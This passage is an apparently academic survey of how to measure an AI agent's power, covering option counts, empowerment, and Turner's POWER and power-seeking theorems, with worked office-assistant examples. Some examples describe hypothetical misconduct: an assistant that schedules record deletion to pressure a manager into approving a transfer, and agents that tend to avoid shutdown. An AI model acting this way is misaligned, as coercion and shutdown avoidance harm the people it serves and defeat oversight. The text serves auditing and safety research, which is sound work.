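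Suppose "report exists" has weight 1, and "records lost" and "money moved" each have weight 3. The Worker scores 1 and the Holder scores 7. Adding ten file formats worth 0.01 each raises the scores only to 1.1 and 7.1, so duplicates no longer matter much. Describing outcomes in finer detail also changes the scores little, provided that the new details get small weights.

Weighting options requires some basis for choosing the weights. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, looked for a ranking that would reflect diversity without using anyone's preferences. He tried several ways of measuring the distance between options and sets, and each led to an impossibility result, meaning that no ranking could satisfy all the conditions at once. His results don't rule out other proposals, but they suggest that diversity is hard to measure without deciding what matters.

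Ian Carter defends a value-free measure in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that freedom has value of its own, apart from the value of being free to do any particular thing. Weighting each option by its worth would miss this, so he measures, in physical terms, the extent of the actions open to a person. Michael Garnett discusses the appeal of such neutrality to people who disagree about what is worth doing but still need a way to tell when someone has become less free. It appeals for the same reason to anyone who has to assess an AI system without knowing its goals.

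*Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* sets out the main difficulty. More diverse options seem to give more freedom, but diversity depends on whether the differences are significant, and significance looks like a judgement of value. The difficulty is worse in software. Overwriting a terabyte of temporary files changes far more of a disk than altering one digit of a bank account number, but the altered digit could send a company's money to a stranger. An evaluator would do better to choose the weights for outcomes openly, so that others can dispute them, than to weight outcomes by file size.

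### Preference for flexibility

Another way to value unused options is to suppose that the person doesn't yet know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who picks a menu now and an item from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains, and that if adding certain items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger version of that menu brings none either. He allowed two menus together to be better than either alone, which can't happen if the person's taste is already fixed and known.

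Kreps proved that anyone who ranks menus consistently in this way acts as if they had a list of possible future tastes. In the form that Sadowski gives, the value of menu A is

V(A) = Σ μ(s) max u_s(x),

where the sum runs over the future tastes s, μ(s) is the probability of each, u_s(x) is the value of item x under that taste, and the maximum is over the items in A. Under each taste the person will pick the best item available, so the menu is worth the average of those best values.

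Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that the office will want its report filed and a 0.2 chance that it will instead want a record deleted at a customer's request. Getting what it wants is worth 10, and anything else is worth 0.

| Menu | If it wants the report (0.8) | If it wants the deletion (0.2) | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| File only | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Delete only | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| File or delete | 10 | 10 | 10 |

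The ability to delete adds 2 to the first menu's value, even though the office uses it only one day in five. A second file format would add nothing unless the office might later prefer it, and an option the office could never want would also add nothing. Kreps's formula therefore needs no separate rule for duplicates or worthless options.

People's choices among menus of options can't reveal how likely they think each of their possible future tastes is. If one taste's probability is doubled relative to the others and the values of options under that taste are halved, every menu keeps its rank. An evaluator therefore has to supply the probabilities. The tastes may also stand for contingencies that people expect but can't foresee in detail, which is how Nehring (1999) interprets the preference for flexibility.

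Counting is a special case. If each of the four endings has one taste that values it at 1 and everything else at 0, and the four tastes are equally likely, then the Worker's menu is worth 2/4 and the Holder's 4/4, which is the option count divided by four. Foster notes that Kenneth Arrow's similar measure can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count when all preferences are possible and equally likely. So using a plain count amounts to assuming that each outcome, however the model describes it, is equally likely to be the one somebody wants. Average attainable value, covered in a later section, applies the same idea to rewards over many steps.

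### The buyer who binds himself

In the cases so far, an extra option was harmful only when an enemy did the choosing, but in bargaining it can also harm the person who holds it. Suppose a seller would accept 5,000 dollars or more for a used car that is worth 10,000 dollars to a buyer. They could settle on any price in between. If the buyer first binds himself to pay no more than 5,000 dollars, and the seller knows the buyer can't go back on it, the seller's best move is to accept 5,000. Giving up the option to pay more has increased the buyer's bargaining power. Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the power to constrain an opponent may come from the power to bind oneself.

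One possible repair is to count joint outcomes, which include the other party's response. Bervoets notes that work on freedom of choice usually gives a person a set of options and lets them choose from it. But a buyer can't choose a sale alone, because the seller has to agree, so the number of outcomes the buyer can reach depends on what one assumes about the seller. Suppose the possible prices run from 5,000 to 10,000 dollars in steps of 1,000. Including "no sale", there are seven possible outcomes.

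| Assumption about the seller | Unbound buyer: outcomes | Lowest price | Bound buyer: outcomes | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Might accept any offer | 7 | 5,000 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Might refuse any offer, so only guaranteed outcomes count | 1 | none | 1 | none |
| Holds out for 8,000 unless the buyer is bound | 4 | 8,000 | 2 | 5,000 |

Counting joint outcomes isn't enough to fix the measure, because the bound buyer never scores higher. The last row does show that he gained the ability to reach a sale at 5,000 dollars. To count that as more power, the measure has to include a prediction of the seller's response and a value for each outcome. The buyer's best available gain then rises from 2,000 to 5,000 dollars.

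One can partly defend counting by specifying when to count. Under the last assumption, a buyer who can bind himself but hasn't yet done so can reach five outcomes: no sale, or a sale at 5,000, 8,000, 9,000 or 10,000 dollars. A buyer who can't bind himself can reach only four. The count correctly ranks the first buyer higher if it is taken before he binds himself. An evaluator who counted afterwards would find only two outcomes and underrate him.

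An AI system could gain power in the same way. Suppose an assistant with the key schedules the records to be deleted at five o'clock unless the manager approves a transfer, and then gives up its own ability to stop the timer. It has fewer options than it had at midday, but more power over the manager. An auditor who looked only for a rise in the option count would miss this gain in power.

### Setting up an option-based measurement

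These examples show that a score can depend heavily on choices that can't be inferred from the score alone. An evaluator should make five of these choices before scoring any agent, and use the same ones for every agent being compared.

| Choice to make | Setting in the office example | Effect of a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions count? | The assistant's alone | With a manager who will lend it a key at midday, the Worker scores 4 |
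| Which outcomes count? | How the day ends | If only the survival of the records counts, the Worker scores 1 and the Holder 2 |
| What grain? | Any deletion is one ending | With ten records tracked separately, the Holder scores 1,026 |
| What horizon? | One step from midday | Two steps from the morning, all three assistants score 4 |
| What do others do? | Nobody intervenes | If someone must approve deletions and transfers, and always refuses, the Holder scores 2 |

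The assumption about other people needs the most checking. An approval step removes an option only if the approver would refuse, and the coding-agent users mentioned earlier rarely refused. Without evidence of refusals, an evaluator should count an option that needs approval as still available.

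## Computing empowerment, the information an agent's actions could carry

Counting options does not work well when actions only sometimes succeed. Empowerment was designed for such cases. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors. They wanted one function that would suit any body in any environment, so that designers would not have to invent and adjust a new one for each case.

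### Channel capacity

A channel is anything that turns an input into an output, such as a telephone line that carries a word and sometimes garbles it. A table of p(y|x), the probability of each output y for each input x, describes it completely. The mutual information between input and output depends on how often the sender uses each input, and the *channel capacity* is its largest value over all choices of these frequencies. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that the capacity is also the fastest rate at which anyone can send messages through the channel while keeping errors as rare as they like.

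For empowerment, the input is a sequence of n actions and the output is what the agent senses afterwards. In state r,

E(r) = max I(A; S | r),

where A is the action sequence, S is the later sensed state, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions p(a) on the sequences. As with information flow, the probabilities p(s|a, r) describe what happens when someone sets the actions from outside.

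The distribution that gives the maximum is only used to calculate the score, so the Holder scores 2 bits at midday even though it always files its report. Salge and colleagues point out that even an agent built to seek empowerment doesn't act according to this distribution. It uses the distribution to score each state it could move to next, then moves to the state with the highest score.

### The office in bits

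When every action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach and sense. It then ranks agents the same way an option count does, and it also counts nearly identical states as separate options. The two measures can rank agents differently when actions can fail. Raising 2 to the power of the empowerment gives an effective number of options.

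| Situation at midday | Empowerment | Effective options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | 1 bit | 2 |
| Key | 2 bits | 4 |
| Key, but each of the four actions ends in an error message half the time | 1 bit | 2 |
| Key, but filing, deleting and moving funds each fail half the time and leave nothing filed | 0.81 bits | 1.75 |
| Computer that picks endings at random | 0 bits | 1 |

To get the third row, suppose the assistant chooses evenly among its four actions. The day ends in an error half the time and in each of the four endings one time in eight, so the entropy of the outcome is 2 bits. Once we know the action, the only remaining uncertainty is whether it worked, which is 1 bit. The difference is 1 bit, and no other way of choosing gives a larger one. The score is lower in the fourth row because a failed deletion looks the same as doing nothing.

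An office shouldn't treat the unreliable key as equal to the ordinary account, though both score 1 bit, because the key gives the assistant an even chance of destroying the records. The scores are also equal only if the assistant gets a single attempt. If it has time for three independent attempts, the key works at least once with probability 7/8, and its score rises to 1.75 bits.

### Why the maximum matters

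Skipping the maximisation and assuming that the agent picks every action equally often takes less computation, but it can give a score that is far too low. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. They put the information under uniform choice at about 0.05 nats, though a closer value is 0.056 nats, or 0.08 bits. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. At capacity, the agent uses the odd action half the time, and the score is exactly 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats. If an assistant had 99 harmless commands and one that wiped the database, the score under uniform choice would barely reflect the dangerous command.

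Longer horizons can make the error worse. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, an agent has two distinct choices in one state, but many sequences of actions lead to a state it can't leave. Under uniform choice, its effective number of options falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps, while at capacity it remains 2.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published a method in 1972 for finding the best distribution when actions are noisy. For example, in a small channel, an assistant can leave the records alone or try to delete them. Deletion works half the time, and a failed attempt leaves no trace.

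1. Start with a distribution that gives every action some probability, such as one half each.
2. Work out how often each result p(s) would occur. Here the records are gone with probability 0.25 and intact with probability 0.75.
3. For each action, compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)], which measures how much that action's results differ from the average. Leaving the records alone gives log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. Trying to delete them gives ½ log₂(0.5/0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.208.
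4. Average these values, using the current probabilities of the actions. The result, 0.311 bits, is the first estimate of the capacity.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2^d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The products are 0.667 and 0.577, which become 0.536 and 0.464.
6. Go back to step 2 and stop when the estimate hardly changes.

| Round | Probability of trying to delete | d(leave alone) | d(try to delete) | Estimate in bits |
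|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The method moves probability towards actions with more distinctive results until all the actions still in use are equally distinctive. In every round the true capacity lies between the estimate and the largest d, so after three rounds we know it is between 0.320 and 0.359 bits. An action that starts at probability zero stays there, so step 1 gives every action some probability. With natural logarithms, the factor in step 5 is e^d(a) and the answer is in nats.

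Computing empowerment is demanding mainly because there are so many action sequences. An agent with ten commands has a million sequences of six steps, and in Jung and colleagues' version the work per round grows with the square of that number. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut, proposed by Tom Anthony and colleagues, that keeps only the short sequences that contribute most and extends those. This makes longer horizons practical, but it can miss a valuable result that the agent would reach by extending a sequence discarded early.

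### What the agent can sense and know

The choice of sensor can change the result. Klyubin and colleagues placed a simulated agent on a grid with a box in the middle and computed its empowerment over five steps. When the agent could both push and see the box, its empowerment was higher near the box, because pushing gave it more ways to change what it saw. When it could push the box but not see it, its empowerment was the same on every square. When it couldn't push the box, its empowerment was lower near the box, which blocked its movement, whether or not it could see the box.

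One objection is that empowerment counts only what the agent can sense. If our assistant's only sensor shows whether a report exists, the Worker and the Holder both score 1 bit, and the measurement misses the Holder's ability to move funds. Salge and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that an agent must perceive its control to be able to repeat it. That is reasonable for a drive that guides a robot, but it's a poor reason to leave something out of an audit, because deleted records are gone whether or not the assistant notices. The mathematics doesn't require S to be the agent's own sensor, so an auditor can use a check of the database and the bank account instead, which brings the Holder's score back to 2 bits.

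A sensor can also be too detailed. If it includes a log of every command, each sequence of commands leaves a different log, so an assistant with ten useless commands and three steps scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Salge and colleagues warn that in such cases every state gets the same high score, so the measure can't be used to compare them. A software auditor should therefore leave the agent's own logs out of S, unless writing to the log matters in itself.

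An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows. Suppose one of two unlabelled buttons saves the records and the other deletes them, and a coin toss decided which is which. An agent that knows which button is which has 1 bit of empowerment. For an agent that doesn't know, each button is equally likely to save or delete the records, so it has 0 bits. Salge and colleagues show that knowing more about the current state never lowers average empowerment. If the agent could easily find out which button is which, the higher figure is safer to report.

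### Horizon and feedback

With a horizon of one step, an agent in a closet scores as high as one in an open field, as long as it isn't next to a wall. With a very long horizon, an agent in a connected maze can reach every square from any starting square, so all squares score the same. The most useful horizons lie between these extremes, and the right length depends on how long the agent will have before anyone checks on it.

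The original definition is *open-loop*, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and observes only the final result. Most real agents react as they go. Suppose the database shows one of two confirmation codes at random and deletes the records only if the assistant enters the same code. An assistant that had to choose a code before seeing the screen would succeed half the time, which gives the same 0.32-bit channel we just worked through. An assistant that reads the screen first can choose whether to delete the records or spare them, which is 1 bit. Open-loop scores therefore understate what an agent can do when it reads the result of each command before choosing the next.

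Philippe Capdepuy's *closed-loop* version allows such reactions. As Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, present it, one takes the maximum over policies and replaces mutual information with *directed information*, which James Massey introduced in 1990:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the next observation O, beyond what earlier observations already gave. Ordinary mutual information would be misleading because it includes influence in both directions. If an assistant types whatever last appeared on its screen, its actions match its observations perfectly, but it controls nothing on the screen, so the directed information from its actions to its observations is 0.

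### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues study the environment's influence on the agent. They define an agent's *plasticity* as the directed information from its observations to its actions, and they extend directed information to compare any two stretches of time. Since the environment's outputs are the agent's inputs, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over it, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. More chips give Alice more possible bets, and so more ways to influence Bob's play.

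The influence in the two directions adds up to the total information shared between actions and observations. That total is limited by how many different signals the agent and the environment can exchange, so an agent can't maximize both kinds of influence over the same period. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, and the mouse learns nothing new by watching it.

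This limit applies to an agent with one fixed way of behaving, so it concerns information that actually flows. It doesn't imply that an agent with a lot of unused access is hard to influence. The hijacked coding agent from the first section had broad access and still followed an attacker's instruction.

### Continuous systems and estimates

The positions of a robot arm or a pendulum vary smoothly. Without noise, the slightest difference in force would lead to a distinguishable result, and the capacity would be infinite. In a simulation with a finite list of actions, nearly every sequence would count as a separate option, so every state would get the maximum score. Researchers therefore add noise, which blurs results that are close together. The noise level determines which outcomes count as duplicates, and Jung and colleagues had to find a suitable level for each task by trial and error.

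Rounding positions is simpler but creates false differences in empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves 0.2 units at a time along a line while the evaluator rounds its position to a whole number. The agent appears more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, because only from 1.5 can one step change the rounded value. Jung and colleagues draw random samples of each action's results and use them in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which avoids artificial boundaries but takes much longer.

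A faster method treats the system as roughly linear with bell-shaped noise. It splits the agent's influence into independent directions with gains gᵢ, divides a limited amount of power P among them, and computes

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢPᵢ).

Changing the power limit P can reverse which of two states scores higher. Suppose one state has a single direction with gain 4 and another has two directions with gain 2 each. With P = 1, the first scores 1.16 bits and the second 1 bit. With P = 4, they score 2.04 and 2.32 bits. Salge and colleagues saw a similar reversal in a simulated pendulum, which swung itself upright when its motor was weak but could stay hanging when the motor was strong. An evaluator who misestimates an agent's strength may therefore misjudge which situations give it the most control.

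When no model of the system is available, one can estimate the information from examples. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende took this approach in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). A *variational* estimate trains a second model, q, to guess from the result which actions the agent took, and uses the inequality

I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s).

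If an assistant with the key chooses among its four actions with equal probability, and the guesser always gives the correct one a probability of 0.7, the estimate is 2 + log₂ 0.7, or about 1.49 bits, below the true value of 2 bits. A poor guesser makes the agent look less powerful than it is, and so does a search that never tries the agent's most effective actions. Either error could lead someone to miss that an AI system has too much power.

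### What empowerment-seeking agents did

The classic experiments, from 2005 to about 2012, used empowerment to drive simulated agents that had no other goal. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or 11 to 46 reachable squares. Squares with high empowerment tended to be close, on average, to all the others. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest empowerment will therefore leave dead ends, but it can get stuck on a square that is better than its neighbours but not the best in the maze.

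Jung and colleagues computed empowerment scores for a standard test problem, a simulated taxi on a small grid. The score rose near a waiting passenger, because picking up the passenger gave the taxi something new to do. They call such places gateways. The administrator key in our office is also a gateway, and an agent driven by empowerment would take it if it could reach the extra endings within its horizon.

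They also tested a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it in one movement. At each step the controller considered all 125 sequences of three actions from each state it could reach next, and chose the action that led to the highest score. The controller swung the pole back and forth until the pole stood upright, then kept it there, almost as efficiently as a controller given that goal. When the controller also had to learn how the pole moved, it needed 3 practice runs, while a standard learning method that knew the goal needed between 23 and 165, depending on how finely it divided the possible positions. The standard method eventually did somewhat better.

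These successes depended heavily on the choice of tasks. A bicycle that has fallen over can do nothing more, so its empowerment is zero, and an agent that seeks empowerment will try to keep riding. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that all their continuous tasks were about survival in this sense. In the hardest, a handstand by a two-part gymnast, they also gave the agent a ready-made balancing action. The experiments show that keeping options open can produce useful behaviour in such tasks, but not that it does so in general.

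### Several agents at once

An agent's empowerment depends on what others do. Suppose two assistants each have a button that switches an archive between open and locked. If the second never presses its button, the first has 1 bit of control over whether the archive ends up open or locked. If the second presses its button on a random half of all days, the first has 0 bits, because both outcomes are equally likely whatever the first does.

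Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, treat the other agents' actions as noise in this way. The agents take turns adjusting their distributions to one another's until none can raise its own score by changing alone. Each then acts to increase its score. In a simulation of two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, a much stronger agent usually stood upright and held the weaker one back. Agents of similar strength could both stand up, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. When one agent worked to raise the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could sometimes stand up even when it was too weak to do so alone. A later section considers AI assistants designed to raise people's empowerment.

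Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. With this tendency alone, the flock lined up and each agent lost most of its control over its own direction. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner had earlier simulated agents designed to keep as many different views as possible open to them, and those agents lined up. Shah and colleagues take this difference as evidence that the choice of sensor matters, though the two models also differ in other ways.

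Treating other agents as noise can underrate an agent that can coordinate with them. If the second assistant still presses at random but tells the first beforehand what it will press, the first regains its full bit. An evaluator who scores a group of AI agents one at a time should therefore check whether they can communicate and, if they can, also score them together as a single agent.

### The objection that empowerment ignores goals

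Empowerment takes no account of what anyone wants. Jung and colleagues note that if the task were to hold the pole at a slant, an agent that maximised empowerment would still push it upright. Salge and colleagues advise against the method when the desired state offers few options. This is a serious limitation for a controller, but less so for a measure of power, because an auditor often doesn't know an AI system's goals, and the system may keep its access after its goals change.

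The objection is stronger when it concerns the people affected. A choice between two file formats counts as 1 bit, and so does a choice between keeping the company's records and destroying them. Empowerment also leaves out the resources an action uses. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, criticise empowerment and similar measures for omitting the energy a system uses. Similarly, in an office, an action that would use up the assistant's whole budget counts as much as one that is free.

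Choosing the sensor carefully helps with part of this. If S detects only whether the records survive, the ordinary account gives 0 bits and the key gives 1, however many file formats there are. An auditor can compute a separate score for each thing the office cares about, such as its records, its funds and its reports. But the scores don't measure how much worse it would be to lose the records than to miss a report, so someone has to supply those values.

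## Weighting options by how well they serve many goals

One way to bring values into a measure of power is to work out how well an agent would do under each of many possible goals and average the results. An evaluator can do this without knowing what the agent wants. Turner and colleagues make two adjustments to this average and call the result POWER. Kreps valued menus in a similar way, by averaging over a person's possible future tastes, but POWER covers agents that act over many steps and collect rewards as they go.

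### The formula

Let V\*_R(s, γ) be the discounted reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows the best policy for reward function R. The evaluator chooses a probability distribution over reward functions. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over that distribution. Only the evaluator is unsure of the goal. The formula assumes that the agent knows its own reward function and pursues it perfectly.

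Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. They multiply by (1 − γ)/γ because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Multiplying brings both totals to 1, so POWER is on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

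Now give each of the office's seven states its own reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At midday, an assistant with k permanent endings to choose from goes to the best one and stays there, so its POWER is the average of the highest of k draws. The chance that all k draws fall below x is x^k, which makes this average

∫₀¹ (1 − x^k) dx = k/(k + 1).

The Worker, with its ordinary account, therefore scores 2/3 at midday, while the Holder and the Deleter both score 4/5. An assistant already in an ending scores 1/2 because it has only one draw. These scores are the same at every discount factor.

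In the morning the score does depend on γ. When γ is close to 1, only the ending matters much, and all four endings are within reach, so POWER is close to 4/5. Taking the key leaves it there, while keeping the ordinary account lowers it to 2/3. Watching for a rise in the score would miss this difference, as it would with an option count over a fixed period. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by defining power-seeking as a comparison between actions, in which one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. By that definition, the Holder sought power in the morning even though its score never rose.

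POWER also accounts for unreliable actions. The key that gives an error message half the time has the same empowerment as the ordinary account. If the error message is an ending with its own random reward, the key's POWER is ½ × 4/5 + ½ × 1/2 = 0.65, slightly below the account's 0.67. The broken computer that picks endings at random has a POWER of 1/2, the same as having one ending.

Turner and colleagues think POWER suits decisions over many steps better than empowerment does, partly because empowerment counts only what the agent can reach at the end of the horizon. They describe two environments that have equal empowerment at every horizon, but the agent can choose an early state and a later state independently in only one of them. POWER is higher in that environment because some goals reward both states.

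### What the evaluator assumes about goals

The scores of 2/3 and 4/5 come from the uniform draws as much as from the office. Other distributions give other scores at midday.

| Which endings carry reward | Ordinary account | Key |
|---|---|---|
| All four, drawn independently and uniformly | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| One of the four at random is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One of the four at random is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 1 |
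| "Report filed" and "nothing filed" drawn uniformly, the others always 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The second row gives the option count divided by four, as Kreps's formula did. In the third, the agent accepts any ending but one, and two endings are enough to avoid it, so the key adds nothing. In the last row, the key opens two endings that have no value under any goal in the distribution. The assistant could still destroy the records, but POWER doesn't count this. An evaluator who based the distribution on the assistant's job description would get this row and conclude that the key gives no power.

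Drawing a separate reward for every state brings back the problem of duplicates. With ten file formats, the Worker's POWER is 11/12, well above the 4/5 of a Holder with one format. Unlike a plain count, POWER has a simple fix. If the evaluator draws one reward for "report filed" and gives it to all ten formats, the scores return to 2/3 for the Worker and 4/5 for the Holder. The evaluator still has to decide which outcomes are similar enough to share a reward, and how close the rewards of partly similar outcomes should be.

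With enough freedom to choose the distribution over goals, one can reach almost any conclusion about which states give an agent more power. Turner and colleagues note, for example, that if the agent is rewarded only for being in a certain state, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if the agent can never leave it.

### Why most reward functions favour the key

Turner and colleagues wanted results that don't depend on one particular distribution. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They say an action tends to be optimal if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

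In the office, swapping two rewards proves that taking the key tends to be optimal. The key opens every ending that the ordinary account does, so a reward function can make keeping the account strictly better only if it gives more reward for being at midday with the account than with the key. Swapping those two midday rewards makes the key strictly better. Each reward function that favours the account therefore has a counterpart that favours the key, but some reward functions, such as one that rewards deleted records, favour the key both before and after the swap.

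A reward of 1 on one state and 0 elsewhere has seven reassignments. The key is strictly better in three of them, where the reward is on deleted records, moved funds or midday with the key. The account is strictly better in one, where the reward is on midday with the account. In the other three, the choice makes no difference. If the reward is replaced with a penalty of 1 on a single state, the assistant can easily avoid a penalty on any ending, so the morning's choice matters only when the penalty is on one of the two midday states. The key and the account are then each strictly better in one case, so "most" in these theorems includes ties.

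If the rewards are independent and uniform, we can calculate the exact share of reward functions for which choosing the key is optimal. When γ is close to 1, the assistant's choice depends mainly on the endings. For half of the reward functions, the best of the four endings is deleting the records or moving the funds, which requires the key. For the other half, the best ending is available with or without the key, so the midday rewards decide the choice, and they favour the key in half of those cases. The key is therefore optimal for 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 of reward functions. When γ is close to 0, only the midday rewards count, and the share falls to 1/2.

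Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. If the possible futures from one state include a copy of those from another, with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions. Actions that lead to the larger set of futures also tend to be optimal, provided no other action leads into either set. Both results hold at any discount factor, but exact copies are rare in realistic models. If an agent cares only about its long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the places where it could finally settle, and heading for a larger set of these tends to be optimal.

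This leads to their best-known result, that an agent maximising its average reward tends to avoid any single permanent ending if it has several others. Models often represent shutdown as one such ending. If the office had a fifth ending in which someone switches the assistant off for good, that ending would be best for only one in five sets of independent rewards. In Pac-Man, getting caught by a ghost leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

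An action that leads to higher POWER isn't always optimal for more goals. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The same would happen in the office if the key opened just one extra ending and required an additional step of unrewarded form-filling. The ordinary account could then reach the best of the three endings for two-thirds of goals, and would reach it sooner. POWER would still be higher with the key, because it averages the value attainable under each goal, and with γ near 1, one more step barely reduces that value.

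### What the theorems assume

The theorems describe agents that follow optimal policies in a finite world whose current state they can always see. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in real tasks usually can't see the full state. Irregular randomness can also break the exact symmetry the proofs need. Turner and colleagues say that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

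POWER also assumes that the agent follows the best policy for each reward function. But it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because there is some policy under which you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function. In their example, one state leads to two endings that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of these each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, a perfect agent scores 2/3 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. An agent that will never find the two rare actions scores 2/3 and 1/2, so the order reverses. An evaluator who wants to know what a given model could do with a key should use this second version, though it requires evidence about the model's skill at pursuing many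 goals.

The last assumption is that every reassignment of rewards counts equally, but AI developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to choose a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. For example, an office that rewards its assistant for having few overdue records unintentionally gives it an incentive to delete them.

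### Decision-makers that can be redirected

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They consider any procedure that selects an outcome based on a parameter, which can be a reward function or anything else that steers the choice. Roughly, a procedure is *retargetable* from a small set of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever a parameter value leads to the small set, there are several distinct ways to permute that value so that it leads to the larger set instead.

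One example is a procedure that reads a setting from 1 to 6 and picks A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. Swapping 1 with any other number redirects the procedure from A to B, and there are five such swaps, so five of the six settings lead to B. The procedure doesn't plan or maximise anything. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that picks A whatever its setting, because that procedure can't be redirected.

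An office assistant that usually brings about whichever ending its instructions name is also retargetable. Two of the four possible instructions need the key, and none requires avoiding it. But an assistant whose developers have blocked it from taking the key is like the procedure that always picks A.

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) claims that useful AI training processes are often retargetable. This is plausible, since developers want to train the same kind of system for many different tasks. He also reports that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. Retargetability therefore addresses the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but not the objection to giving every goal equal weight, because the share is calculated over all settings and developers use only a few of them.

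### POWER on simulated grids

Edouard Harris computed POWER in simulations where an agent can stay in its cell of a grid or move to a neighbouring one. He drew a reward for each cell uniformly between 0 and 1, found the best policy for each set of rewards and averaged the results. On a grid of three cells by three, POWER was higher in the centre than in a corner. For a very short-sighted agent, which cares only about the next cell, POWER is k/(k + 1), where k is the number of cells it can choose from. This gives 3/4 in the corner, where it has three choices, and 5/6 in the centre, where it has five.

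In a maze, with γ at 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest in dead ends, and junctions scored about the same wherever they were. With γ at 0.99, the highest scores were in a few cells near the middle of the maze, from which the agent could get anywhere quickly. A grid of 220 cells showed the same pattern. Harris took this as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete, because they would value the same few places.

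The differences between those places are small, however. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, neighbouring cells in the maze can differ by at most 0.01. Harris's maps scale their colours to the highest and lowest scores on each map, so they show which cells are best but not whether the differences are large enough to matter. Irreversible steps, such as taking the key or getting shut down, can produce differences that remain large as γ approaches 1.

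Harris then put two agents on a grid, one representing a person and the other an AI system with an advantage over that person. Even when their goals didn't conflict, the agents on average competed over positions, because places that served one agent well across its possible goals tended to serve the other badly. The experiments support the idea that agents can get in each other's way even when their goals are compatible. But they were small simulations with random goals, so we can't infer from them how often this happens in other settings.

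### Useful goals and pursued goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, would help to achieve almost any final goal, and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. Philosophers call this the *instrumental convergence* thesis. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and the stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

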